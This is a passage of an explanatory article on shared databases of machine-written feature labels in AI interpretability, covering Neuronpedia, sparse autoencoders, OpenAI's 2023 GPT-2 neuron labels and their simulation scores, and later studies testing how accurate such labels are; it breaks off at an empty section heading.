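# Shared databases of machine-written feature labels in AI interpretability

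## What feature labels are and why researchers share them

A feature label is a short text, often only a few words, that describes one small part of the activity inside a language model. Other language models write almost all of these labels, and public websites store them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, search the labels to find parts worth examining, read them on diagrams, and quote them in papers to explain their findings. The best-known database is Neuronpedia, an open-source platform built by Johnny Lin. As of 2026, visitors can search more than 50 million entries there.

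One Neuronpedia page describes feature 21474 at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The number is only the feature's position in a list of 24,576. Its label is "references to characters and elements from the Star Wars universe". Such pages also show passages of ordinary web text and highlight the tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes) on which the feature is active. This page also lists the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next, starting with "Skywalker", "Awakens", "Vader" and "Kenobi". The feature is active on about 0.13% of tokens, which would be roughly 4,000 in a sample of about 3.1 million, the size of the page's own.

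The page also has a second label, from a newer model: "references to the Jedi and their related characters or concepts". This label looks narrower and may be too narrow, since "Solo" and "Trooper" are also among the likely next tokens, and neither Han Solo nor a stormtrooper is a Jedi. Readers can find out by testing the feature on new text. When Neuronpedia's makers announced its tools for this kind of feature, they demonstrated them on 21474 by typing in a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, and the feature was active on those names. They offered the test because a feature's strongest examples "can be misleading".

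### From activations to features

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is a unit that computes one of these numbers. Researchers can study a neuron by collecting the passages on which its activation is high and looking for what they have in common. Often the passages have nothing in common because the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

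The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) summarizes. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each one as a direction, a pattern spread across many neurons. The directions overlap, but the overlap is tolerable because only a few of them are in use on any one token.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this packing. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation and computes how strongly each feature is present. Its second half, the decoder, adds the features back together to rebuild the activation. Leaving out a constant offset, the rebuilt activation is

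$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the original activation, $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $z_j$ is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features on any given token. The standard training rule penalises two things at once, the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the strengths. The second penalty pushes the SAE towards explanations that use few features.

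A toy model with two neurons and three features shows why both penalties matter. Let the direction for Star Wars be (1, 0), for contracts (0.6, 0.8), and for recipes (0, 1). A contract at strength 2.5 sets the neurons to (1.5, 2). A recipe at strength 2 sets them to (0, 2). The second neuron has the value 2 both times, so anyone who studied it alone would find a neuron for contracts and recipes. Now the model reads a contract for Star Wars toys, with the Star Wars feature at strength 2 and the contract feature at 1:

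$$2\,(1,\,0) + 1\,(0.6,\,0.8) + 0\,(0,\,1) = (2.6,\;0.8)$$

An SAE receives only (2.6, 0.8) and has to recover the strengths 2, 1 and 0. Accurate reconstruction isn't enough to identify them, because Star Wars at 2.6 plus recipes at 0.8 gives the same two numbers. A person reading that result would conclude that the text was about cooking. The penalty on total strength favors the correct strengths, which add up to 3 instead of 3.4.

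With thousands of features, an SAE may not settle on the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 directions they had chosen, some far more common than others. All four SAE designs they trained explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, mostly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. Real models differ from this artificial setup, and nobody has a list of their true directions to compare with. Still, the result is a reason to treat an index number as identifying only a direction that helped to rebuild activations, which the model may or may not use for anything a person would recognise.

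The case for using SAE features anyway is that they are easier to describe than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, compares 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote a description of each and then used it to predict activations on held-out text. Its predictions were markedly more accurate for the features. So part of the evidence for SAEs comes from machine-written labels.

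Many of the labelled features on public sites come from SAEs. Some come from transcoders, which also use a small number of active features, but learn to predict a layer's output from its input.

### Why language models write the labels

Researchers use machines to label features because an SAE can have millions of them, which makes reading each one by hand infeasible, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. At one minute each, 50 million entries would take one person more than 400 working years to read.

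Researchers therefore use language models to write and score the labels. The explainer receives activating examples, which are passages on which the feature is active, usually with the activation strength marked on each token. It then writes a line describing what the passages have in common. The scorer receives the label without the true activations and predicts where the feature will be active. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the label's score. One model can fill both roles. The scorer can be asked for its predictions in several ways, which measure slightly different things.

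An explainer typically works from the examples where a feature is most active, which leaves out the weaker and often more varied cases. The examples can also be very short. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that the stored examples for one SAE on GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long, cut around the point of strongest activity. If the feature was responding to something fifty tokens earlier, the example does not include it.

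Different explainers also label the same feature differently. On Neuronpedia, feature 24047 at layer 8 of GPT-2 small has the label "words related to actions or instructions" from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a label about the verb "do" and its variations from GPT-4o mini. These labels would lead to quite different predictions of how strongly the feature activates on a recipe full of commands. Neuronpedia's three labels for a Gemma-2-2B feature, each from a different explainer, agree much more closely. All three concern examples, but one specifies the word "example" followed by a comma, and another covers illustrative cases in general.

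A broad label and a narrow one can fit the same examples but differ on when else the feature will be active. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which proposes another way of writing labels, lists a feature that Neuronpedia describes as "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The most active token in its top examples is consistently "forever", so the label "forever" would fit them too. Only the broad label implies that the feature will also be active on "permanent" or "immortal". More passages containing "forever" can't test that, so researchers would need passages containing those other words.

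### Three claims in one line of text

A reader can take the feature label "apologies" (an invented example) in three ways. It can be an activation claim, that the feature is active on text that contains apologies; an effect claim, that the feature makes the model apologise; or a concept claim, that the feature is where the model represents the idea of an apology. These claims are easy to confuse, but any of them can be true while the other two are false.

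A hypothetical feature detects the words "sorry" and "apologise". In all the text anyone has run through the model, those words appear only in apologies, so the activation claim is true of that text. But raising the feature only makes the model end its sentences sooner. The feature also has no link to the idea of apology, since it would stay at zero for "I should never have said that to you", which apologises without using either word.

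A different feature is active at the last word of a customer's complaint, just before the company's reply begins. The text contains no apology yet, so the activation claim is false. Raising the feature makes the model write "Sorry", so the effect claim is true. The concept claim can still be false, because the feature may make that particular word more likely without representing what apologising is.

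The concept claim can also be true on its own. For example, a model might use a feature to determine whether two characters have reconciled. The feature would be active in stories where an apology is owed but inactive on letters that open with "I am sorry". Steering it, which means raising or lowering its activation to see how the output changes, would alter the model's answer about whether the characters are friends again without adding apologies to its writing. The label "apologies" would then name the idea correctly but poorly describe both the text that activates the feature and the feature's effect on the output.

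Each claim needs its own evidence. Passages of text, including new ones written to expose errors in the label, test the activation claim. Steering tests the effect claim. The concept claim needs both kinds of evidence, plus tests that separate the idea from everything that usually accompanies it. A scorer that predicts activity from a label tests only the activation claim. Chen notes, drawing on earlier work on neurons, that a label can score well on this test and still miss what the unit causes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) therefore gives every feature separate input and output scores.

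What a feature responds to sometimes matches its effect on the model's output. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the company's researchers turned it up, the model's replies began to centre on the bridge. For other features, the match is less close. One in Llama-3.1-8B has the Neuronpedia label "concepts related to the interpretation and understanding of machine learning models", but it promotes the plainer tokens "explanation", "explain" and "understandable". Both can be true if the feature is active on technical writing and makes a common word more likely. But somebody who wanted to make a model talk about machine learning would be wrong to choose this feature based on its label.

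Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a harder case. An older labelling method gave one feature the label "citation numbers". Lin's newer method also shows the explainer the token that follows each point of peak activity, which for this feature was always "8", and it produced the label "say 8". The new label describes an effect on the model's output, but the evidence for it is still a pattern in text. Lin notes that the tokens the feature most directly promotes are unrelated to 8, though the feature may well act through later layers, which that list would miss. Steering the feature would show whether it makes the model say "8".

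Introductory material tends not to separate the claims. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, an older documentation page, calls each feature a "thing that the model knows". *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), a Google explainer for general readers, starts with labels drawn from activating examples, then refers to the concept that a feature represents, and then advises raising the feature to get more of that concept. Each of those steps can fail, though the simplification is reasonable for a first lesson.

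### Labels as epistemic infrastructure

In *Sustaining knowledge and governing its infrastructure in the digital age*, Mounier and Dumas Primbault use the historian Paul Edwards's 2010 definition of knowledge infrastructure as networks of people, artefacts and institutions that generate, share and maintain knowledge. A shared label database is knowledge infrastructure in this sense. Many researchers rely on it to decide where to look and what they have found, usually without repeating the work behind the labels. The founders of Neuronpedia compared the platform to the shared stores of genetic data in biology and hoped it would help interpretability researchers reach consensus.

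Relying on shared labels is sensible because no research group can label tens of thousands of features afresh for each project. By June 2025, Lin reported a record of 100,000 automated requests a day to the platform, and users had generated almost 5,000 attribution graphs, diagrams that trace which features led a model to a particular output. For some layers of Gemma-2-2B, hovering over a feature in such a graph shows its label by default. Lin says that a label spares people from reading the top examples, but that there are many times when labelling fails.

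When researchers search for features by meaning, they use labels to decide where to look. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, presents machine-written descriptions as a quick way to find features worth steering.

Feature labels also shape what researchers conclude. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) describes using Neuronpedia to "investigate and verify" the meaning of features that had come up in steering experiments, though looking up a label falls short of verification. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) shows how labels can mislead. In that study, a Gemma 3 model graded summaries of news articles, and the researchers selected 140 features whose activity separated good summaries from bad. Neuronpedia had labels for 113 of them. The largest recognisable groups concerned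 numbers (36 features) and code (21), and only a handful of labels related to the quality of writing. Yet the selected features helped to predict how human experts had rated the summaries. The paper concludes that a label made from general web text describes how a feature behaves on that text, but not necessarily what it does in a particular task. If the researchers had trusted the labels, they might have discarded a real finding. Labels that happened to suit their hypothesis could equally have misled them.

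*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper on how AI agents use software tools, uses shared labels more cautiously. It builds its own short labels from activating examples and treats Neuronpedia's descriptions as a cross-check "rather than as ground truth". But a cross-check adds little when both labels come from the same top examples. Similarly, ten papers that repeat the same stored label together provide only one piece of evidence for it.

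Labels can be reused without the features they were written to describe. *AxBench* (2025), a test of methods for detecting and steering concepts, starts from lists of labels for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public set of SAEs. It samples 500 labels at a time and has a language model write training and test texts for each. Because the texts are based only on the label's wording, a label that misdescribes its feature makes no difference to most of the methods compared. The exception is the SAE features themselves, since a mislabelled feature can fail to detect or steer a concept it doesn't represent, and that failure counts against the SAE. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) later used 500 of these concepts to compare two ways of steering Gemma-2-2B, neither of which involves an SAE.

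## OpenAI's 2023 neuron labels and the simulation score

On 9 May 2023, OpenAI released a machine-written label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. No earlier project had labelled so much of a language model. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) credits Nick Cammarata with the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, and William Saunders with the original method for scoring the explanations. Researchers later used the same approach on SAE features. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for example, used it to compare features with neurons.

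The neurons are the hidden units of the model's MLP layers. These layers process each token separately and alternate with attention layers, which move information between tokens. Before this work, people had mostly inspected neurons by hand.

### Explain, simulate, score

OpenAI's method has three steps. In the first, GPT-4 acts as the explainer and writes the label. According to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, GPT-4 receives the activating passages as a list, with each token on its own line next to its activation.

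Next, GPT-4 acts as the scorer and uses the label to predict a number for every token. OpenAI called this simulation, because GPT-4 stands in for the neuron. The last step compares the simulated numbers with the true ones by their Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's true activation on token $i$, $s_i$ is the simulated activation, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are their averages across tokens. The result, called the simulation score, is 1 if the true and simulated activations rise and fall in perfect proportion, and around 0 if they have no linear relation.

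Suppose a model reads "flights to Denver from Boulder" as five tokens, and one neuron's activations on them are (0, 0, 8, 0, 2), strong on "Denver" and weak on "Boulder". A scorer predicts (0, 1, 9, 0, 0) from the label "the city of Denver". It predicts (5, 0, 5, 0, 0) from the label "air travel", since Denver has a busy airport.

All three lists have an average of 2. Subtracting it leaves (−2, −2, 6, −2, 0) for the true activations, (−2, −1, 7, −2, −2) for the Denver predictions and (3, −2, 3, −2, −2) for the air travel predictions. The scores are then

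$$r_{\text{Denver}} = \frac{4+2+42+4+0}{\sqrt{48}\,\sqrt{62}} \approx 0.95 \qquad r_{\text{air travel}} = \frac{-6+4+18+4+0}{\sqrt{48}\,\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.53$$

The ranking is sensible, but the Denver label gets 0.95 while missing Boulder. A scorer that predicted (0, 0, 8, 0, 0) would also miss Boulder and get 0.97. The highest activations dominate the sum, so a label that locates the peak can score very well even if it is wrong about all the weaker ones. Doubling all the predictions, or adding 3 to each, would leave the score unchanged, so the score doesn't measure whether the predicted activations are the right size. A scorer may not need the label to find the peak, since Chen later found that sequence order alone can beat GPT-4's simulator.

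### How the labels scored

The "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly, according to *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper. Over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Predictions with a score of 0.8 explain 64% of the variance in the activations on the scored passages when optimally rescaled. OpenAI added that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that there were many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand.

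OpenAI also paid contractors to write labels, and their labels were better than GPT-4's, so some of the poor scores were due to GPT-4's labeling. Others could come from a scorer that failed to apply a good label, or from a neuron that no short phrase fits, and the score alone doesn't show which cause applies. Scores rose when a stronger model wrote the labels, and also when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on the neuron's activations on them. The method did worse on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

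The researchers acknowledged that a label may not capture what a neuron responds to, because the neuron may be polysemantic or respond to one thing that people have no word for. The labels also leave out a neuron's effects. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter or add one to a count of sentences, and the same label would fit both. Even a high-scoring label describes only a correlation, so it could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. The method was also expensive. EleutherAI later estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features by earlier methods would cost about $200,000.

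### Testing the labels with the highest scores

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues, mostly from Stanford University, examined the labels that should have been the most reliable. About 1,700 labels, or 0.6% of the total, had a score of at least 0.8, and the team drew 300 of these at random. The team read each label as a strict claim that the neuron is active on all the text the label covers and on no other text.

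To look for false positives, sentences where the label predicts activity but the neuron does not activate, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. To look for misses, they searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covers it. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and removed the faulty or ambiguous ones.

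On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the text that fitted its label (precision 0.64), and the label covered only half of the test items that activated the neuron (recall 0.50). The neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and it was also active on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, labeled "color-related words", responded to violet and pink but not to magenta.

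These labels had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with randomly chosen neurons. Among the 300 labels, however, a higher simulation score did not mean a more accurate label. The correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1, perhaps partly because all 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow weakens any correlation.

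Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a high score. OpenAI computed the score on ten passages per neuron, five with the highest activations and five drawn at random. Imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label predicts is wrong. The scorer can reveal the error only if a passage contains "2001", and if a fraction $p$ of the corpus does, the chance that at least one of the five random passages will is

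$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one passage in 10,000 mentions 2001, that chance is about 1 in 2,000, so the label would almost always get a perfect score. The test that Huang and colleagues built would reveal the label's flaw, because half of the test's matching sentences would contain "2001". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, had noticed during the original project that the explanations tended to be too broad.

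Their test counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, which was stricter than OpenAI's claim to explain only the strongest activations. Some of the misses could therefore be weak responses that the label wasn't meant to cover. The false positives are harder to excuse, because the neuron didn't respond at all to words that plainly fitted the label.

Some labels are also too vague to test. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Without an answer, it is unclear whether the label is wrong when the neuron doesn't activate on a question mark. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", which is similarly ambiguous. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might work better than English.

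The researchers then tested the effect claim, that the neuron stores the concept the model uses. For a neuron labeled "years", they record its activation when the model reads "The year after 2000 is". When the model then reads "The year after 2023 is", they replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

Single neurons rarely carry that much information, so the researchers swapped groups of them. They chose four concepts that appear in about 80,000 of the labels (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) and gave the model tasks such as converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming a capital city. For each task they ranked the neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's labels and scores, by how closely a neuron's activations tracked the concept in the test sentences, and at random. They then swapped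 the top 1%, the top 6% and so on, up to all of them.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label changed the answers about as often as neurons chosen at random, so the labels would have been little help to an engineer deciding which neurons to edit. Number labels did better than random, but still far worse than choosing the neurons whose activations tracked the concept. A better choice was therefore possible. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked a concept most closely accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's claims, because OpenAI had said that its labels didn't cover neurons' effects.

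### When the choice of text changes the meaning

Huang and colleagues tested finished labels on new sentences, but the passages used to write a label can also mislead. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by finding the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. In a set of 164,246 sentences from the question site Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs, such as Johnny Cash's or Eric Clapton's. A person reading only these sentences would probably have labelled the neuron "song titles" or "questions about songs".

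The researchers then repeated the search on other texts, keeping the model and neuron the same. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. The researchers drew 25 neurons at random and showed two annotators the top ten sentences for each. They mixed in the top sentences for 33 random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons, and 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. The annotators didn't know which kind of set they were reading. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Across the four datasets in the study, a neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns.

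The figure for random directions is the most damaging because their top sentences looked just as meaningful, though nobody would expect an arbitrary combination of neurons to stand for a single concept. A clear theme in a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit stands for that theme.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to how BERT represents sentences. Each sentence is a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar sentences close together, and a neuron is one direction in that space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often close to each other, so they tend to share a topic. The datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so the top ten sentences for the same neuron can suggest a different topic in each dataset.

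Some directions did have a more general meaning. The researchers tracked how often particular words appeared as they moved along a neuron's direction, and counted the pairs of neuron and word for which the frequency rose or fell steadily. It did so for 27% of the pairs in the novels, but for only 7.4% in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

A neuron in this study is one of the 768 numbers that represent a whole sentence, whereas a neuron in OpenAI's project is a hidden unit of an MLP layer. The percentages therefore don't apply to GPT-2 XL. The study's warning is still relevant to OpenAI's labels, because GPT-4 also wrote them from the passages in one corpus that activated each neuron most. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test any interpretation on several datasets. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what neurons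 add to a model's output. They list Bolukbasi and colleagues' result and the poor fit of OpenAI's labels among the reasons the field moved away from neurons.

### Neuron labels return in 2026

Cammarata, by then at the interpretability startup Goodfire, reopened the question in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He recalls that the 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Neurons in Qwen3-32B, one of Alibaba's models, can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts each sign as a separate pole. He now estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

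Much of Cammarata's argument is about what counts as one job for a neuron. He describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A labeller who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. In another case, an analysis tool had assigned several unrelated jobs to a neuron for the Titanic. Cammarata found that in many of those passages the next word was "boat". The tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

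The models, the tools and the standards for calling a neuron interpretable all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so the increase does not measure progress on one scale. Cammarata himself calls the audits preliminary and warns that the figure depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on "what you view as 'one thing'".

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that Christopher Potts, who worked on the Stanford tests, considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture, because he estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

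Goodfire published fuller evidence on 10 November, together with an online atlas of neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations into modes by these connections. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron before describing it, whereas in 2023 GPT-4 had usually written a neuron's label from a single set of passages.

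Tigges and colleagues put the descriptions through four tests. In detection, a judge model reads the description and predicts whether the neuron will be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy alternative because, as Huang and colleagues pointed out, it seldom contains the near misses that expose a label as too broad. The figure is also a poor guide to how well a description would work as a search tool. If a neuron is active in 10 of 10,000 passages and the judge is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages, it would find nine or ten of the active ones and wrongly flag about 500 others.

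Mode classification tests whether the judge can tell a neuron's modes apart. It matters most for neurons with a rare mode, such as a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would still pass most detection tests, because few passages are about tornadoes.

The simulation test still predicts activations token by token, as in 2023, but replaces the correlation with a measure of how the activations affect the model's predictions. The researchers switch a neuron off, which makes the predictions worse, then supply the simulated activations and measure how much of the damage they repair. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if switching a neuron off lowered the model's accuracy by 10 units and the best possible repair restored 8, the simulated activations would restore about 5.8. This is stronger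 evidence than a correlation because it weights errors by how much the model depends on them. The result applies only to strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence. It does not show how well the descriptions fit the weaker activations that Huang and colleagues counted.

For input synthesis, a model uses the description to write new text, and the researchers check how strongly the neuron responds. The new text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised the themes of one dataset, like "song titles" for BERT's neuron 221, would be unlikely to produce such text. But the test measures only the neuron's strongest response, so a model given the faulty label "year 2000 and 2001" could write a passage full of both years and pass because of "2000" alone.

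The oldest objection, that an explanation should hold up on unfamiliar text, still applies to the rest of the evidence. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises it about Goodfire's conclusions, asking which prompts and documents they rest on. The post suggests testing explanations on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and malicious prompts. It reports no results from such tests, so it points to missing evidence rather than a known failure. The missing evidence matters for AI safety because researchers want to understand models partly to foresee what they will do in unusual situations.

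In a mixture-of-experts model, the router may also act as a hidden choice of dataset, since each expert's neurons only receive the tokens it sends them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examined two such models and found that neurons looked unusually selective when judged on those tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens by a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

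Even good labels would also take a long time to read, because there would be so many of them. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group is planning a labelling study to test Cammarata's figure of 90%.

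## Neuronpedia: how a label is made, stored and shown

In the summer of 2023, Johnny Lin began turning OpenAI's neuron labels into a public website. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates his code repository to 21 June, six weeks after OpenAI's release. Lin had just moved on from a startup and had asked 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, what to do next. 80,000 Hours introduced him to William Saunders, who had devised OpenAI's scoring method and began advising Lin informally. Neuronpedia started as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Within about three weeks, Lin had turned it into a game, hoping its players would build a Wikipedia for neurons.

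### A word game about neurons

The game showed players one neuron at a time as a puzzle, with the passages that activated it most as clues. Players could vote for an existing label or write their own. A language model then scored each new label using OpenAI's simulation method. Lin later added pixel art, leaderboards, an item shop and a mode in which players checked other people's labels.

Lin hoped to use the scored labels to train models that could explain neurons accurately. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players eventually wrote more than 10,000 labels, and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. Players who liked the existing label could vote for it instead of writing a new one, so the new labels probably went mostly to neurons that GPT-4 had labelled badly. The result therefore doesn't show that players were better than GPT-4 on a typical neuron.

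Lin also thought the scores often ignored context. In his example, a neuron's strongest activations are on "cat" in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best label would mention the colour before the cat, but "the word 'cat'" often got the higher score. A passage about a cat with no colour would help distinguish the two labels, but, as with the "year 2000 and 2001" label, the passages used for scoring would rarely include one. Lin considered training a better scorer, letting players do the scoring, and replacing the language model with fixed text-matching rules.

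Scoring was also expensive, at about $0.24 per score. Lin paid for it himself at first, so he limited players to three new labels a day and later ten. At that price, scoring 50 million labels once would cost $12 million.

When Lin launched the game, he published a list of ways it could fail. Neurons might be the wrong unit to label, even the best human labels might not be good, and the scoring method might be bad and impossible to improve. Some players worried that seeing an existing label first would bias their own reading of the clues. Lin had shown the labels to discourage near-duplicates, because if "banana" and "bananas" split the vote, a worse label could win. Neel Nanda suggested a button for marking polysemantic neurons as a mess.

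Lin closed the game in early 2024, following the direction of Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who had trained SAEs on GPT-2 small. Lin later explained that the game served only one part of one research question, and that he wanted to help more researchers with a wider range of interests. The game had also been hard to design. Lin had noted that a neuron, unlike a Wordle puzzle, may have no right answer, which can make the scoring seem unfair.

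### From game to research platform

The new Neuronpedia hosted SAE features and tools for studying them. Its makers used OpenAI's method to label the features in Bloom's SAEs, and called the method imperfect but a useful start. Machines now wrote the labels in bulk, though users could still add their own.

On 31 March 2025, Lin made Neuronpedia's code open source and released more than four terabytes of data. The release covered 11 models and contained over 60 million features and other units, 50 million labels and 3 billion activations. Anyone could then run a private copy of the site or adapt its code. By late 2026, Neuronpedia listed more than 40 models and held over five terabytes of data, including SAEs from Google DeepMind, Alibaba and OpenAI. It also offered newer tools such as natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text.

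The site has recently returned to neurons. On 9 November 2026, its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million neurons and 1.3 million community explanations. Even if each explanation described a different neuron, only about 15% of the neurons would have one. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* attributes the neuron explanations to "community researchers".

### How a feature gets its label

Before a feature can have a label, somebody has to collect examples of its activity. The project's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, use a sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in total. The software runs the model and the SAE over this text and records where each feature is active.

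The sample limits what any explainer can find. One feature at layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B is active on 0.046% of tokens, so the explainer has about 1,400 active tokens to examine. A feature for a rare language or an obscure file format might have few or none. The passages are also too short to show that a feature depends on something a page earlier.

The explainer receives some of these examples and a prompt. Neuronpedia names each method of choosing the examples and wording the prompt, and users choose the explainer model separately. The oldest of these methods is OpenAI's. According to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, Lin modified it to work with newer models.

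The eleuther_acts_top20 method, adapted from EleutherAI's work, uses the top 20 examples, as its name indicates. Its labels can be long. One on Neuronpedia describes the suffix "-ers" in words such as "manufacturers" and "lecturers", and has a second sentence about "-er".

Neuronpedia's own method, *np_acts-logits-general*, gives the explainer fewer instructions and relies more on its intelligence. The explainer receives 24 tokens around each peak of activity, the token at the peak, and the ten tokens that the feature most directly promotes. OpenAI's original method does not include the promoted tokens, which are evidence about the feature's output.

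| Method | What the explainer sees | Example of a label |
|---|---|---|
| oai_token-act-pair | Top passages, with an activation for every token | "names of places or locations" |
| eleuther_acts_top20 | The top 20 passages | Two sentences about words ending in "-ers" and "-er" |
| np_acts-logits-general | 24 tokens around each peak, the peak token and the ten most promoted tokens | "browser developer tools" |

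The labelling method has several variants. Neuronpedia describes one, `np_max-act`, as forcing the explainer to be concise and leaving out the promoted tokens. Its labels include "so", "many" and "Bro". Another, `np_max-act-logits`, produced the label "say 8".

The Llama feature above has two labels. OpenAI's method, with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, produced "sentences that explain the purpose of a document". EleutherAI's method, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced a much broader label about explanatory or instructional text in technical documents, tutorials and other resources. Both the method and the explainer differ, so this pair can't show which caused the difference between the labels.

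Feature 3553 at layer 6 of Gemma-2B allows a cleaner comparison because all three of its listed labels come from OpenAI's method. GPT-4o mini's label describes economic agreements or negotiations, while the labels from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o describe place names. The excerpt next to all three labels cites the journal *Science of the Total Environment*, which fits none of them well. For another feature in the same SAE, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o both wrote labels about small and medium-sized businesses. Running a second explainer is therefore an easy way to find some doubtful labels.

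### What the site records about a label

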